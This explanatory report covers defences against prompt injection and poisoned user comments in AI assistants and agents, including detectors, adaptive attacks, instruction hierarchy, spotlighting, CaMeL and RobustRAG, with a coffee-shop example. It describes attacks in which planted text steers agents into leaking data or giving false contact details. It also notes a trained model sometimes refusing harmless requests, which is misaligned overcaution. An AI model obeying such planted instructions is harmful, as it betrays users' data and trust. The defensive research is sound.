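Even a careful reviewer may approve a post that contains hidden text. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* describes how researchers at Legit Security used hidden comments to control the responses GitHub's assistant gave other users.

A fixed rule can remove some invisible text, whatever the text says. GitHub deletes HTML comments and other hidden characters from users' posts before its Copilot cloud agent reads the posts. The agent also never receives comments written by people who lack permission to change the project.

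A screening rule catches only the kinds of hidden text it covers. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) tested a fake council notice about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI assistants. The text-extraction software removed two of them, one in an HTML comment and one in an image description. The other four reached the model, including three that the page's styling hid from human readers. The assistant identified these four as untrusted and followed none of them, but Saxton cautions that a model's refusal is not a dependable control.

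A help centre can accept only plain text in comments, which leaves fewer places to hide text. It can also show reviewers the exact text the model will receive instead of the rendered page. Neither measure stops visible instructions or false claims.

### What detectors measure

The most common injection detector is a *text classifier*, a small model trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. It gives each new text a score, and the software flags anything above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises the *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless text that the detector flags.

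Detectors' scores vary greatly from one test to another. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared 15 classifiers after adjusting each to flag 1% of the harmless text in each test. The table shows the share of attacks that four of them caught.

| Detector | Emails, tables and code (BIPIA) | Results from simulated office, travel, banking and chat tools (AgentDojo) | Product names in a simulated shop (τ-bench) |
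|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

PIGuard scored high because its training data included 1,116 examples from the BIPIA test. The training data also included most of the attacks that Liu used in the simulated shop, but as short prompts instead of text inside product records, and PIGuard caught those attacks no more often than unfamiliar ones. Detectors seem to work best on text with the same form as their training examples. A shop therefore learns little from a detector's advertised score and would need to test the detector on its own comments.

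False-positive rates also differed widely between detectors. At their normal settings, the 15 detectors flagged between none and more than 90% of the harmless results from the simulated tools. These rates were more consistent across tests, and a detector that flagged a lot of harmless text from one set of simulated tools tended to do the same with the other. A popular detector from the company Protect AI flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 66.9% of harmless records from the simulated customer-service systems. PIGuard gave its highest score to a message that read only "Password updated."

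Long documents also cause false positives. Prompt Guard 2 flagged almost none of the harmless tool results in Liu's study, but *LongPIBench* (2026) reports that it flagged 41% of harmless documents in a résumé-screening task and 95% in an email-summarising task.

Detectors also commonly mistake honest text for an attack when it resembles one. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained a detector that scored above 0.98 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. It still flagged about a third of harmless prompts on security-related subjects. They chose these prompts to be difficult, so the figure doesn't predict errors on ordinary traffic. But none of their own detectors, at any threshold, achieved both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 10% or less on those prompts. Training on harmless lookalikes nearly eliminated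 these false alarms on similar examples, but not on text from public collections.

A help centre contains many sentences that read like instructions. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that a full set of defences wrongly flagged or restricted 5.7% of legitimate passages, mostly ones with instruction-like language, such as technical documentation.

Researchers can also look for signs of an attack in the internal activity of the model reading the text. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on this activity in eight models. Given a random case with a planted instruction and a random case without one, the classifiers scored the planted case higher 93% to 98% of the time, even with unfamiliar attacks and tasks. These figures do not give the false-positive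 rate at any particular threshold.

Some models carried this signal but still followed the planted instruction. When the researchers used the signal to add a short warning to the model's reasoning, the attack success rate on one model fell from 34.6% to zero. The method requires access to a model's internal activity, although a small open model could also detect attacks in the records of other models' work. The researchers trained the classifiers on planted instructions, so the results do not show that the classifiers would detect a false phone number.

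### A hundred honest comments for each hostile one

A detector with a low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms, because hostile comments are rare. Suppose a site receives 100,000 comments, 10 of them hostile, and its detector catches 95% of hostile comments and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. On average, it would flag about 1,000 honest comments and fewer than 10 hostile ones.

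- **Hostile comments caught:** 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 on average
- **Honest comments held:** 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000
- **Honest comments held for each hostile one caught:** 1,000 ÷ 9.5 ≈ 105

Fewer than one in 100 of the comments held for review is hostile. A moderator who spent 30 seconds on each would need more than eight hours to check them all, and might start approving comments without reading them after dozens of false alarms in a row.

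Overall accuracy hides this problem. A filter that approved every comment would be right 99.99% of the time and catch nothing. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) makes a similar point about data from a Microsoft contest, where high accuracy is easy to reach because fewer than 1% of the submitted attacks fully succeeded.

*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes the closest test to a real comment queue, using 806 harmless comments and bug reports from Reddit and GitLab, a code-hosting site, along with 84 planted ones. The best single detector was a prompt asking GPT-4o whether each text contained a malicious instruction. It caught 61% of the planted posts and wrongly flagged two of the harmless ones. The next table applies these and other measured rates to the same 100,000 comments.

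| Detector | Hostile comments caught, out of 10 | Honest comments held | Honest comments held per hostile one caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector in the example | 9.5 | 1,000 | 105 |
| GPT-4o, as tested by Liu and colleagues | 6.1 | 250 | 41 |
| Five detectors combined, as tested by Liu and colleagues | 6.1 | 2,480 | 410 |
| Lakera Guard on fake safety warnings, as tested by Zendel and colleagues | 2.2 | 8,000 | 3,600 |

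The five detectors combined caught no more planted posts than GPT-4o alone, but flagged ten times as many honest ones. These false alarms do more damage if software discards a whole page because of one flagged comment, and Liu and colleagues estimate that the combined detectors would cause it to reject about 15% of harmless pages.

The last row gives results for Lakera Guard, a commercial detector built to find instructions. It flagged 22% of the fake safety warnings but also 8% of genuine reviews. Because it was not designed to detect false claims, these results reflect the gap in protection more than the product's quality.

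Hostile comments may be much rarer than one in 10,000 on most sites, which would make these ratios worse. Sites that attackers target may see more. In either case, screening will wrongly flag some honest users, especially those who write about security or give technical instructions.

### Attackers who know the filter

All these rates come from attacks that weren't adjusted to the detector. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker knows the defence and changes the text until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of them against prompt injection, using adaptive attacks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

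For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to succeed. The automated attacks used the result of each attempt to improve the next. More than 500 people also took part in an online competition to defeat defences by hand. The attackers had ample computing power, and the automated attack on filters received the detector's score after each attempt.

| Kind of defence | Number tested | Attack success rate |
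|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the model's instructions | 3 | More than 95% on all three |
| Training the model to resist attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Filters that screen text | 4 | More than 90% on three, 71% on PIGuard |
| Hidden tests of whether a text has redirected a model | 2 | 95% on one; the researchers got past the other in every case |

Several of these defences had stopped almost all the attacks on fixed lists. One that relies on training had let through only 2% of them, but 96% of the adaptive attacks succeeded against it. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

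Many of the texts that got past the filters did not look harmful. Nasr and colleagues explain that a detector could not flag them without also flagging many more texts that were honest. A site therefore can't solve the problem by lowering its detection threshold, because it already has a long queue of false alarms.

The success rates are for determined attackers who could keep trying, so they don't mean that nine out of ten planted comments would get through. The researchers also used different tests for different defences, so the 71% for PIGuard is a poor reason to rank it above the others.

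Defenders reply that a filter still makes attacks harder and stops people who copy an attack they found online. Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks, as one part of a broader defence. This argument is fairly strong, since much of the planted text researchers have found on the web is crude. Ahmed and colleagues tested a combination of filters before and after the model and rules about which text has authority on 5,080 prepared samples. It reduced the attack success rate from 71.4% to 11.3%, with a false-positive rate of 4.8%.

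A website can also make repeated attempts harder by keeping the detector's score secret, limiting how often a new account posts, and closing accounts whose posts it has rejected. Nasr and colleagues did not place such limits on their attackers. Keeping the score secret gives less protection if anyone can download the detector and test posts on it in private.

Other adaptive tests have had mixed results. When Liu and colleagues rewrote planted comments by hand to remove explicit instructions, GPT-4o's detection rate fell from 70% to 36%. The classifiers that read models' internal activity did much better, scoring 0.956 to 1.000 (where 1 is perfect) under two kinds of adaptive attack. But one attack searched for text that would fool the agent, without trying to evade the classifier, and the other only added a sentence asking the model to conceal its awareness. An attacker who could see the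 classifier's score might evade it more often.

### When the moderator is a language model

GPT-4o's result on Reddit and GitLab posts shows why a site might want a language model as its moderator. A large model can recognize a disguised request that a small classifier misses. It can also compare a comment with trusted information. If the coffee shop gives its moderator model the official repair number, the model has a good chance of detecting a comment that lists a different number. An injection detector would not check for that.

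However, the moderator has to read the hostile text and may follow instructions in it. Ahmed and colleagues point to this weakness in an earlier defence that used a second model to rewrite users' messages before the main model received them. Unit 42 found hidden instructions that people had written to exploit the same weakness in AI advertisement checkers, though none of these attempts is confirmed to have succeeded.

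The damage an attack can do depends on what the moderator model is allowed to do. If it can only approve a comment or hold it for human review, a successful attack gets one bad comment approved. If it can also delete posts and ban users, a planted instruction might get honest customers banned or their posts deleted. A moderator model needs no access to orders or email, and it can judge each comment separately so that one comment can't influence the decision on the next.

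### Waiting before the assistant can use a comment

The coffee shop can also delay indexing comments that pass every check, much as Carlini and colleagues proposed for Wikipedia's snapshots. It should expect to catch less this way than Wikipedia would, because few people read the comments under an article on descaling and fewer still would recognise a wrong phone number. When a moderator deletes a comment, the shop should remove it from the index immediately so that the assistant stops using it.

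The shop can publish a comment for human readers but withhold it from the assistant. This greatly reduces the harm from false alarms. The 1,000 honest comments in the earlier example would still appear on the page immediately. The assistant would miss some useful information until somebody checked the comments, and human readers would still see any false claims.

Some claims need confirmation as well as time. Zendel and colleagues added a request for independent support to three models' instructions, which cut the success rate of fake warnings from 68.4% to 3.6%. But the request also applies to true warnings. The first customer to report a burst steam valve on a coffee machine would have no independent support either, so the assistant might keep recommending the machine until somebody else got hurt.

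## 2024 to 2026: Recording where text came from and limiting what it can cause

The coffee shop cannot tell from the text of a comment whether its report of a burst steam valve is true, but it knows which account posted the comment and whether that account bought the machine. If the shop stores this information with the comment, staff can check the report quickly, and the assistant can present it as one buyer's experience. The shop can also limit what its AI systems can do after reading customers' text, so that a malicious comment does little damage even if it gets past every filter.

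### What to record about a passage

A search system needs only a passage's text and its embedding to find it. A provenance record adds who wrote the passage and how it reached the knowledge base. For the comment with the false repair number, a useful record might look like this:

| Field | Example | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Account 20817 | Staff can find everything else the account posted |
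| Account status | Four days old, no purchases | The software can give the comment less weight |
| Place | Comment under the repair article | The comment stays distinct from the shop's own words |
| Time | Posted March 3, indexed the same day | Staff can work out which answers might have used it |
| Edits | Phone number added on March 9 | Staff can spot a change made after a moderator approved the comment |
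| Path | Copied from the web page, split into two chunks | Staff can find every copy |

When selecting passages, the shop can use this record to exclude comments from answers about contact details, so that phone numbers come only from articles its staff wrote. Ranking comments lower is less strict, but it fails when the false comment is the only passage that matches the question. The software can also use the record to label customers' comments for the model, and staff can use it to clean up after a comment turns out to be false.

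A shop that runs its own comment system already has most of this information, but a chatbot plugin that copies finished web pages receives the article and the comments as one text. Kaya and colleagues built a prototype called UGCBuster to separate them. Websites usually put customers' text in particular blocks of a page's code, so the tool groups text by its position in the code and uses a language model to look for signs such as usernames, dates and question threads. The plugin can then leave out the customers' text, send it for review or mark it as untrusted.

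The researchers checked UGCBuster by hand on three pages from each of ten real shops. It found the blocks that customers had written, with one false positive. Scanning cost about $0.05 a page on average, or about $50 for a shop with 1,000 pages. The test was small and covered only shops. The tool doesn't show which customer wrote a block or whether the account deserves trust.

### Removing everything that came from a comment

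Deleting the false comment may leave its claim in other places. The shop's drafting tool might have used the comment in a new help article, and the ticket assistant might have saved the phone number in its notes. Neither copy carries the stranger's username. The article now appears under the shop's name, and a filter would detect nothing unusual in it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how researchers trace information through agents, argues that unsafe behaviour can come from a text's influence as well as its content.

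To undo the damage, the shop needs every derived item to list its sources. Staff could then work through the following steps:

1. Stop the search system from returning the comment.
2. Find every chunk, draft article and saved note that lists the comment as a source.
3. Delete those items, or rebuild them from their remaining sources.
4. Find the answers and actions that relied on them, then warn customers or reverse the actions where possible.

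The last step requires a log of which passages the model received for each answer. Most of the plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied did not show shop owners this information.

Clean-up is harder when the assistant has rewritten an honest ticket and a dishonest one as a single note, because deleting the note also deletes the honest information. It would be better for the shop to write a new note from the honest ticket, but it can do this only if it kept both sources. None of the benchmarks that Chu surveyed tests attacks that build up over several sessions, so buyers have little evidence of how well any product would withstand them.

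### Telling the model whose words it is reading

Once software has recorded that a passage came from a customer, it can pass that information to the model, usually by putting the passage in a message with a low-priority role. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritize instructions according to the role of the message they appear in.

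The model should still follow a lower-priority instruction that fits the higher-priority ones. For example, a developer's car-sales assistant should speak Spanish if a user asks it to. To teach this, the researchers split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into pieces and placed them at different priority levels. They trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if the lower-priority instruction were absent.

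They simplified the case of web pages and tool results by training the model to ignore every instruction in them. The trained model resisted attacks much better, including kinds it hadn't been trained on, but it sometimes refused harmless requests.

The difficulty is that the same sentence can be information in one task and an unwanted instruction in another. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of one email that conflicts with the developer's rules in one situation and contains no instruction for the model in the other.

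OpenAI has since improved the training. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, had one model repeatedly rewrite conflicting messages until they worked against the current version of GPT-5-Mini, then trained GPT-5-Mini on the results. A short program checked each reply, so the training didn't depend on another model's judgement. When human testers adapted their attacks to the model, the trained version followed the higher-priority instructions in 88.2% of cases, up from 63.8% before training. Its answers were preferred to those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, down from 71%.

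A shop that uses a small open model cannot assume that labels have this effect. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave eight open models contradictory instructions in the system and user messages. Three models favoured the system message, three favoured the user message, and the label made no clear difference to the other two. In *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026), a four-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 95.8 on identifying languages, but only 4.5 when lower-priority text contradicted the task. Special training raised the second score to 70.7, but the same training raised a Llama model's score only from 0.6 to 15.2.

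Better training also makes a wrong label more dangerous. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) treats correct labelling as a security requirement, because models learn to give text under a privileged label more influence. Seven of the plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied put customers' text under the most privileged label.

### Marking the text itself

Software can also mark untrusted text by changing its appearance, a method that Microsoft researchers named *spotlighting*. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested three versions on 1,000 artificial documents, each containing an instruction to reply with one particular word. The developer's instructions explained the marking and told the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

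| Method | What the software does | Attack success rate when GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | Inserts the document unchanged | About 50% to 60% |
| Delimiting | Puts a symbol before and after the document | About half the unmarked rate |
| Datamarking | Puts a symbol between all the words | 3.1% |
| Encoding | Converts the whole document into a code that the model can read | 0.0% |

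Datamarking did not reduce GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four ordinary language tests, but encoding did, because the model made mistakes when decoding the text. GPT-4 handled encoded text well. Hines and colleagues advised against relying on delimiters because an attacker who learned the symbols could imitate them.

Google later tested a similar method on emails given to Gemini, inserting a marker after every eight characters. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), this worked mainly by breaking up the words of the attack, which made the model less likely to recognise them as an instruction. The model had not necessarily learned to respect the boundary, and the researchers expected weaker protection in some languages. In the adaptive tests by Nasr and colleagues, attackers also defeated all three defences that added wording to the model's instructions.

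Kaya and colleagues' water-bottle experiment suggests that simple tags help most when the role label is wrong. On OpenAI's models, when software put the customer's comment in a separate system message, tags around the comment cut the attack success rate from 24–38% to 2–8%. When the comment already had the correct tool label, tags made little difference. The researchers also used a model to write stricter instructions for the chatbot's tools, such as a fixed list of channels it could send notifications to. This reduced attack success by 40% to 75%.

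Labels and marks are easy to add, so developers have little reason to leave them out. But they only make the model less likely to follow a stranger's instructions, so an agent with access to customers' orders also needs limits that still apply when the model follows those instructions.

### Separate models for reading and acting

In 2023 Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models. One plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text, while the other reads untrusted text but has no tools. Google DeepMind turned this idea into a working system called CaMeL in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it as a break from two and a half years of little progress.

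*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works. The planning model receives the user's request and a description of the available tools, and writes a short program. The reading model extracts or summarises information when the program calls for it. Separate software runs the program and records where each value came from.

In this design, planted text cannot add a step, because the planning model finished the program without reading that text. The text can still change a value that a legitimate step uses, such as the recipient's address in an email, so the software checks each value's origin against the developer's rules before it runs a tool. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes these checks as limits on the agent's actions that can work even if an attacker has corrupted the model's plan.

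Suppose a customer opens a ticket at the coffee shop about a leaking machine. The ticket also contains an instruction to look up somebody else's order and include the delivery address in the reply. An employee asks the assistant to draft the reply.

1. **Recording:** The software stores the ticket with the sender's account and the time, and labels its text as a customer's.
2. **Planning:** The planning model receives the employee's request but not the ticket. It writes a program that extracts the problem and order number, fetches the order, finds a help article and drafts a reply to the sender.
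3. **Reading:** The second model reads the ticket and fills in the problem and order number. The planted instruction might lead it to supply the other customer's order number.
4. **Checking:** The order number came from the ticket, so the software compares it with the sender's account. The order belongs to someone else, and the software refuses to open it.
5. **Drafting:** If the number is correct, the second model writes a reply from the order and the article. The software takes the reply address from the sender's account, not from the ticket.
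6. **Approving:** If the draft includes a refund, an employee sees the amount, the order and the customer's claim before any money moves.

The shop could add the check in step 4 without the rest of CaMeL by building a lookup tool that opens only the sender's orders. CaMeL is more useful when an agent has many tools and the developer can't foresee every way of combining them.

The instruction planted in the ticket might still make the reading model write a rude or misleading draft, which the employee would have to notice. A customer whose machine works could also claim that it leaks, and every check would pass because the claim did come from that customer.

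### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where a central agent hands parts of a job to specialised agents. They adapted AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks, and ran 949 attack cases for each model and setting.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
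| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, but the researchers caution that this may depend on which attacks they used. In a large test with adaptive attackers, every leading model failed at least sometimes. CaMeL's protection should depend less on the attacker's wording, because its planning model never reads the attacker's text.

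On AssetOpsBench, a separate set of 112 professional tasks without attacks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) had described CaMeL as performing comparably to an unprotected agent on AgentDojo, so the loss seems to depend on the tasks and the number of agents involved.

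One reason for the loss is that the planning model has to write its program before it receives any data. An ordinary agent can inspect a database's reply before choosing how to parse it, but CaMeL's planner needs the format in advance, so the researchers had to add descriptions of every tool's output to get reasonable results. At the coffee shop, a ticket that turns out to describe two unrelated faults might not fit the plan.

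The attacks that still succeeded all exploited a gap in protection between agents. In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, which contained a planted instruction, and the central agent put the summary into its request to a third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as its user's words and also emailed the data to an outside address. All three agents were running CaMeL, but they lost the record of where the text came from when one agent wrote to another.

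Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the gap by sending instructions and data through separate channels and keeping the data's record attached. After this change, no attack in the test succeeded. Usefulness fell by another 3.2 points on AssetOpsBench, or by 0.85 for the two strongest models. They ran all these experiments without rules about which data could go where, so the results show how well CaMeL protects an agent's sequence of actions but do not cover the kind of check that stopped the wrong order number in the coffee shop.

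Provenance can disappear inside a single agent too. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) points out that the markers recording where a value came from are lost once the value enters a model's conversation, for example in a summary. If a developer lets the planning model read the summary of a ticket, the customer who wrote the ticket can influence the plan.

### Giving an agent only two of three powers

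Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test for the many companies that will not rebuild their agents around CaMeL. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of the following: exposure to untrustworthy input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers harmful changes, such as an unauthorised refund.

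| Coffee shop system | Reads strangers' text | Reaches private data | Changes things or sends messages | Within the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help-centre assistant | Yes | No | No, it only answers the person asking | Yes |
| Agent that reorders stock from the shop's own records | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ticket assistant whose replies staff approve | Yes | Yes | Only after approval | Yes, with supervision |
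| Ticket assistant that looks up orders and replies alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces a diagram that labels any two of the three powers "Safe", which is too strong. An agent that reads comments and edits help articles could publish a false repair number without access to any private data. Cline's issue sorter had no publishing token, but an attacker could use it to reach a job that had one. A company therefore has to count what an agent can reach indirectly through shared files and other agents.

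The limit to one session is another weakness. An assistant could save a note from a stranger's ticket on Monday and read it on Friday while working with private records. The Friday session might appear to contain no untrusted text unless the note includes its origin.

Besides read-only mode, Supabase's database connection has settings that restrict the assistant to one project and switch off groups of tools. Supabase also recommends CaMeL to companies that run the whole system, including the model. Willison quotes a 2025 paper on design patterns for secure agents that makes the same trade-off. Its patterns deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. This may be a small sacrifice for a support desk, since most tickets need the same few actions.

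Human approval works best when requests are rare. If the coffee shop receives 300 tickets a day and an employee spends 20 seconds approving each reply, the checks take 100 minutes, and after 299 harmless replies the employee may not read the last one carefully. If only 15 tickets involve refunds and the software requires approval only for those, the checks take five minutes. Provenance records can reduce the number further by limiting requests to cases where a stranger's text influenced a risky action. Each request should also show where the important details came from, so the employee can see, for example, that a bank account number came from the ticket and not from the customer's file.

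Interim advice from Britain's NCSC in August 2026 supports this emphasis on limits. OpenAI's guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), adds that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it may do there. OpenAI asks security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for and to keep its tasks within permitted bounds. The ServiceNow demonstration showed why this matters, because the agent had an administrator's valid rights while following a ticket writer's instructions.

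### Answering from each passage separately

None of these limits stops an assistant from repeating a false phone number. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed a defence called RobustRAG in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. An ordinary system gives the model all the retrieved passages together, so one false passage can influence how it reads the rest. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately, so that a false passage can corrupt only one answer, and then combines the answers.

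With a fixed set of possible answers, the system can simply take a vote. Suppose the coffee shop's assistant retrieves ten passages about the repair line:

| Retrieved passages | Votes for the right number | Votes for the false number | No answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine correct, one false | 9 | 1 | 0 | Right number |
| Four correct, six false | 4 | 6 | 0 | False number |
| The shop's article, one false, eight irrelevant | 1 | 1 | 8 | Tie |

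In the first case, the false post loses however persuasive it is, because the attacker controls one vote and the right number leads by eight. In the second case, one person posts the same false number from six accounts and so gets six votes. The third case may be the most realistic for a small shop, whose repair number might appear in only one article. Voting needs several honest sources, and Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot work unless useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones.

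Free-form answers are harder to count because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" mean the same thing. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer and discards those that appear in too few answers. In the short-answer tests, the threshold was three answers or one-fifth of the answers that were not "I don't know", whichever was smaller. With ten such answers, a keyword had to appear in at least two, so RobustRAG would drop a number from a single false post. The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again.

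The researchers tested this on 100 questions about recent news, with ten passages from Google Search for each. They used Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023. Without an attack, the ordinary system answered 69% of questions correctly and the keyword version answered 71%. When the researchers inserted one passage in the style of PoisonedRAG, the ordinary system gave the attacker's answer to 80% of questions, compared with 15% for the keyword version.

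Xiang and colleagues also proved that some answers would stay correct whatever one malicious passage contained, even if the attacker knew exactly how the defence worked. Few other defences against poisoning offer such a guarantee. The guarantee covered only 38% of the news questions, and that share fell as the number of malicious passages grew, reaching zero when five of the ten passages were malicious.

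RobustRAG was 1.16 to 3.65 times slower than the ordinary system. It also lost more quality on longer answers. When Mistral-7B wrote short biographies without an attack, an automated grader's average score fell from 78.4 out of 100 to 64.8 with the keyword version and to 71.2 with another version. The researchers did not test questions that require combining facts from several passages, which would be difficult for a system that reads each passage alone.

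Provenance records can make the vote fairer. If all six accounts appeared in the same week and none bought a machine, the shop could count their posts as one source, and the right number would win four to one. Xiang and colleagues did not use information such as dates and search rankings, because attackers can manipulate it. The shop's own sales records are harder to fake, although an attacker could buy six cheap items. The shop doesn't need a vote for its repair number, because it can always use the one in its own article.

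Voting can also suppress a true warning, such as the first report of a burst steam valve. The shop should send such a report to staff instead of letting the other reviews outvote it.

### What a verified author proves

A provenance record can be complete and accurate even when the text is false. The companies that Microsoft found planting favourable memories in assistants were all real businesses, so an identity check would not have flagged them. A genuine customer may also lie to get a refund or misremember a phone number. Knowing the author helps the shop hold that person responsible and review their other posts, but the shop still has to check the claim.

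Cryptographic signatures have the same limit. C2PA is a standard for attaching a signed record of origin and edits to images, videos and other files. If a customer uploads a video of a burst steam valve, a valid record could show which device or program signed the file and whether anyone has altered it since, but not why the valve burst or whether the customer had damaged the machine first.
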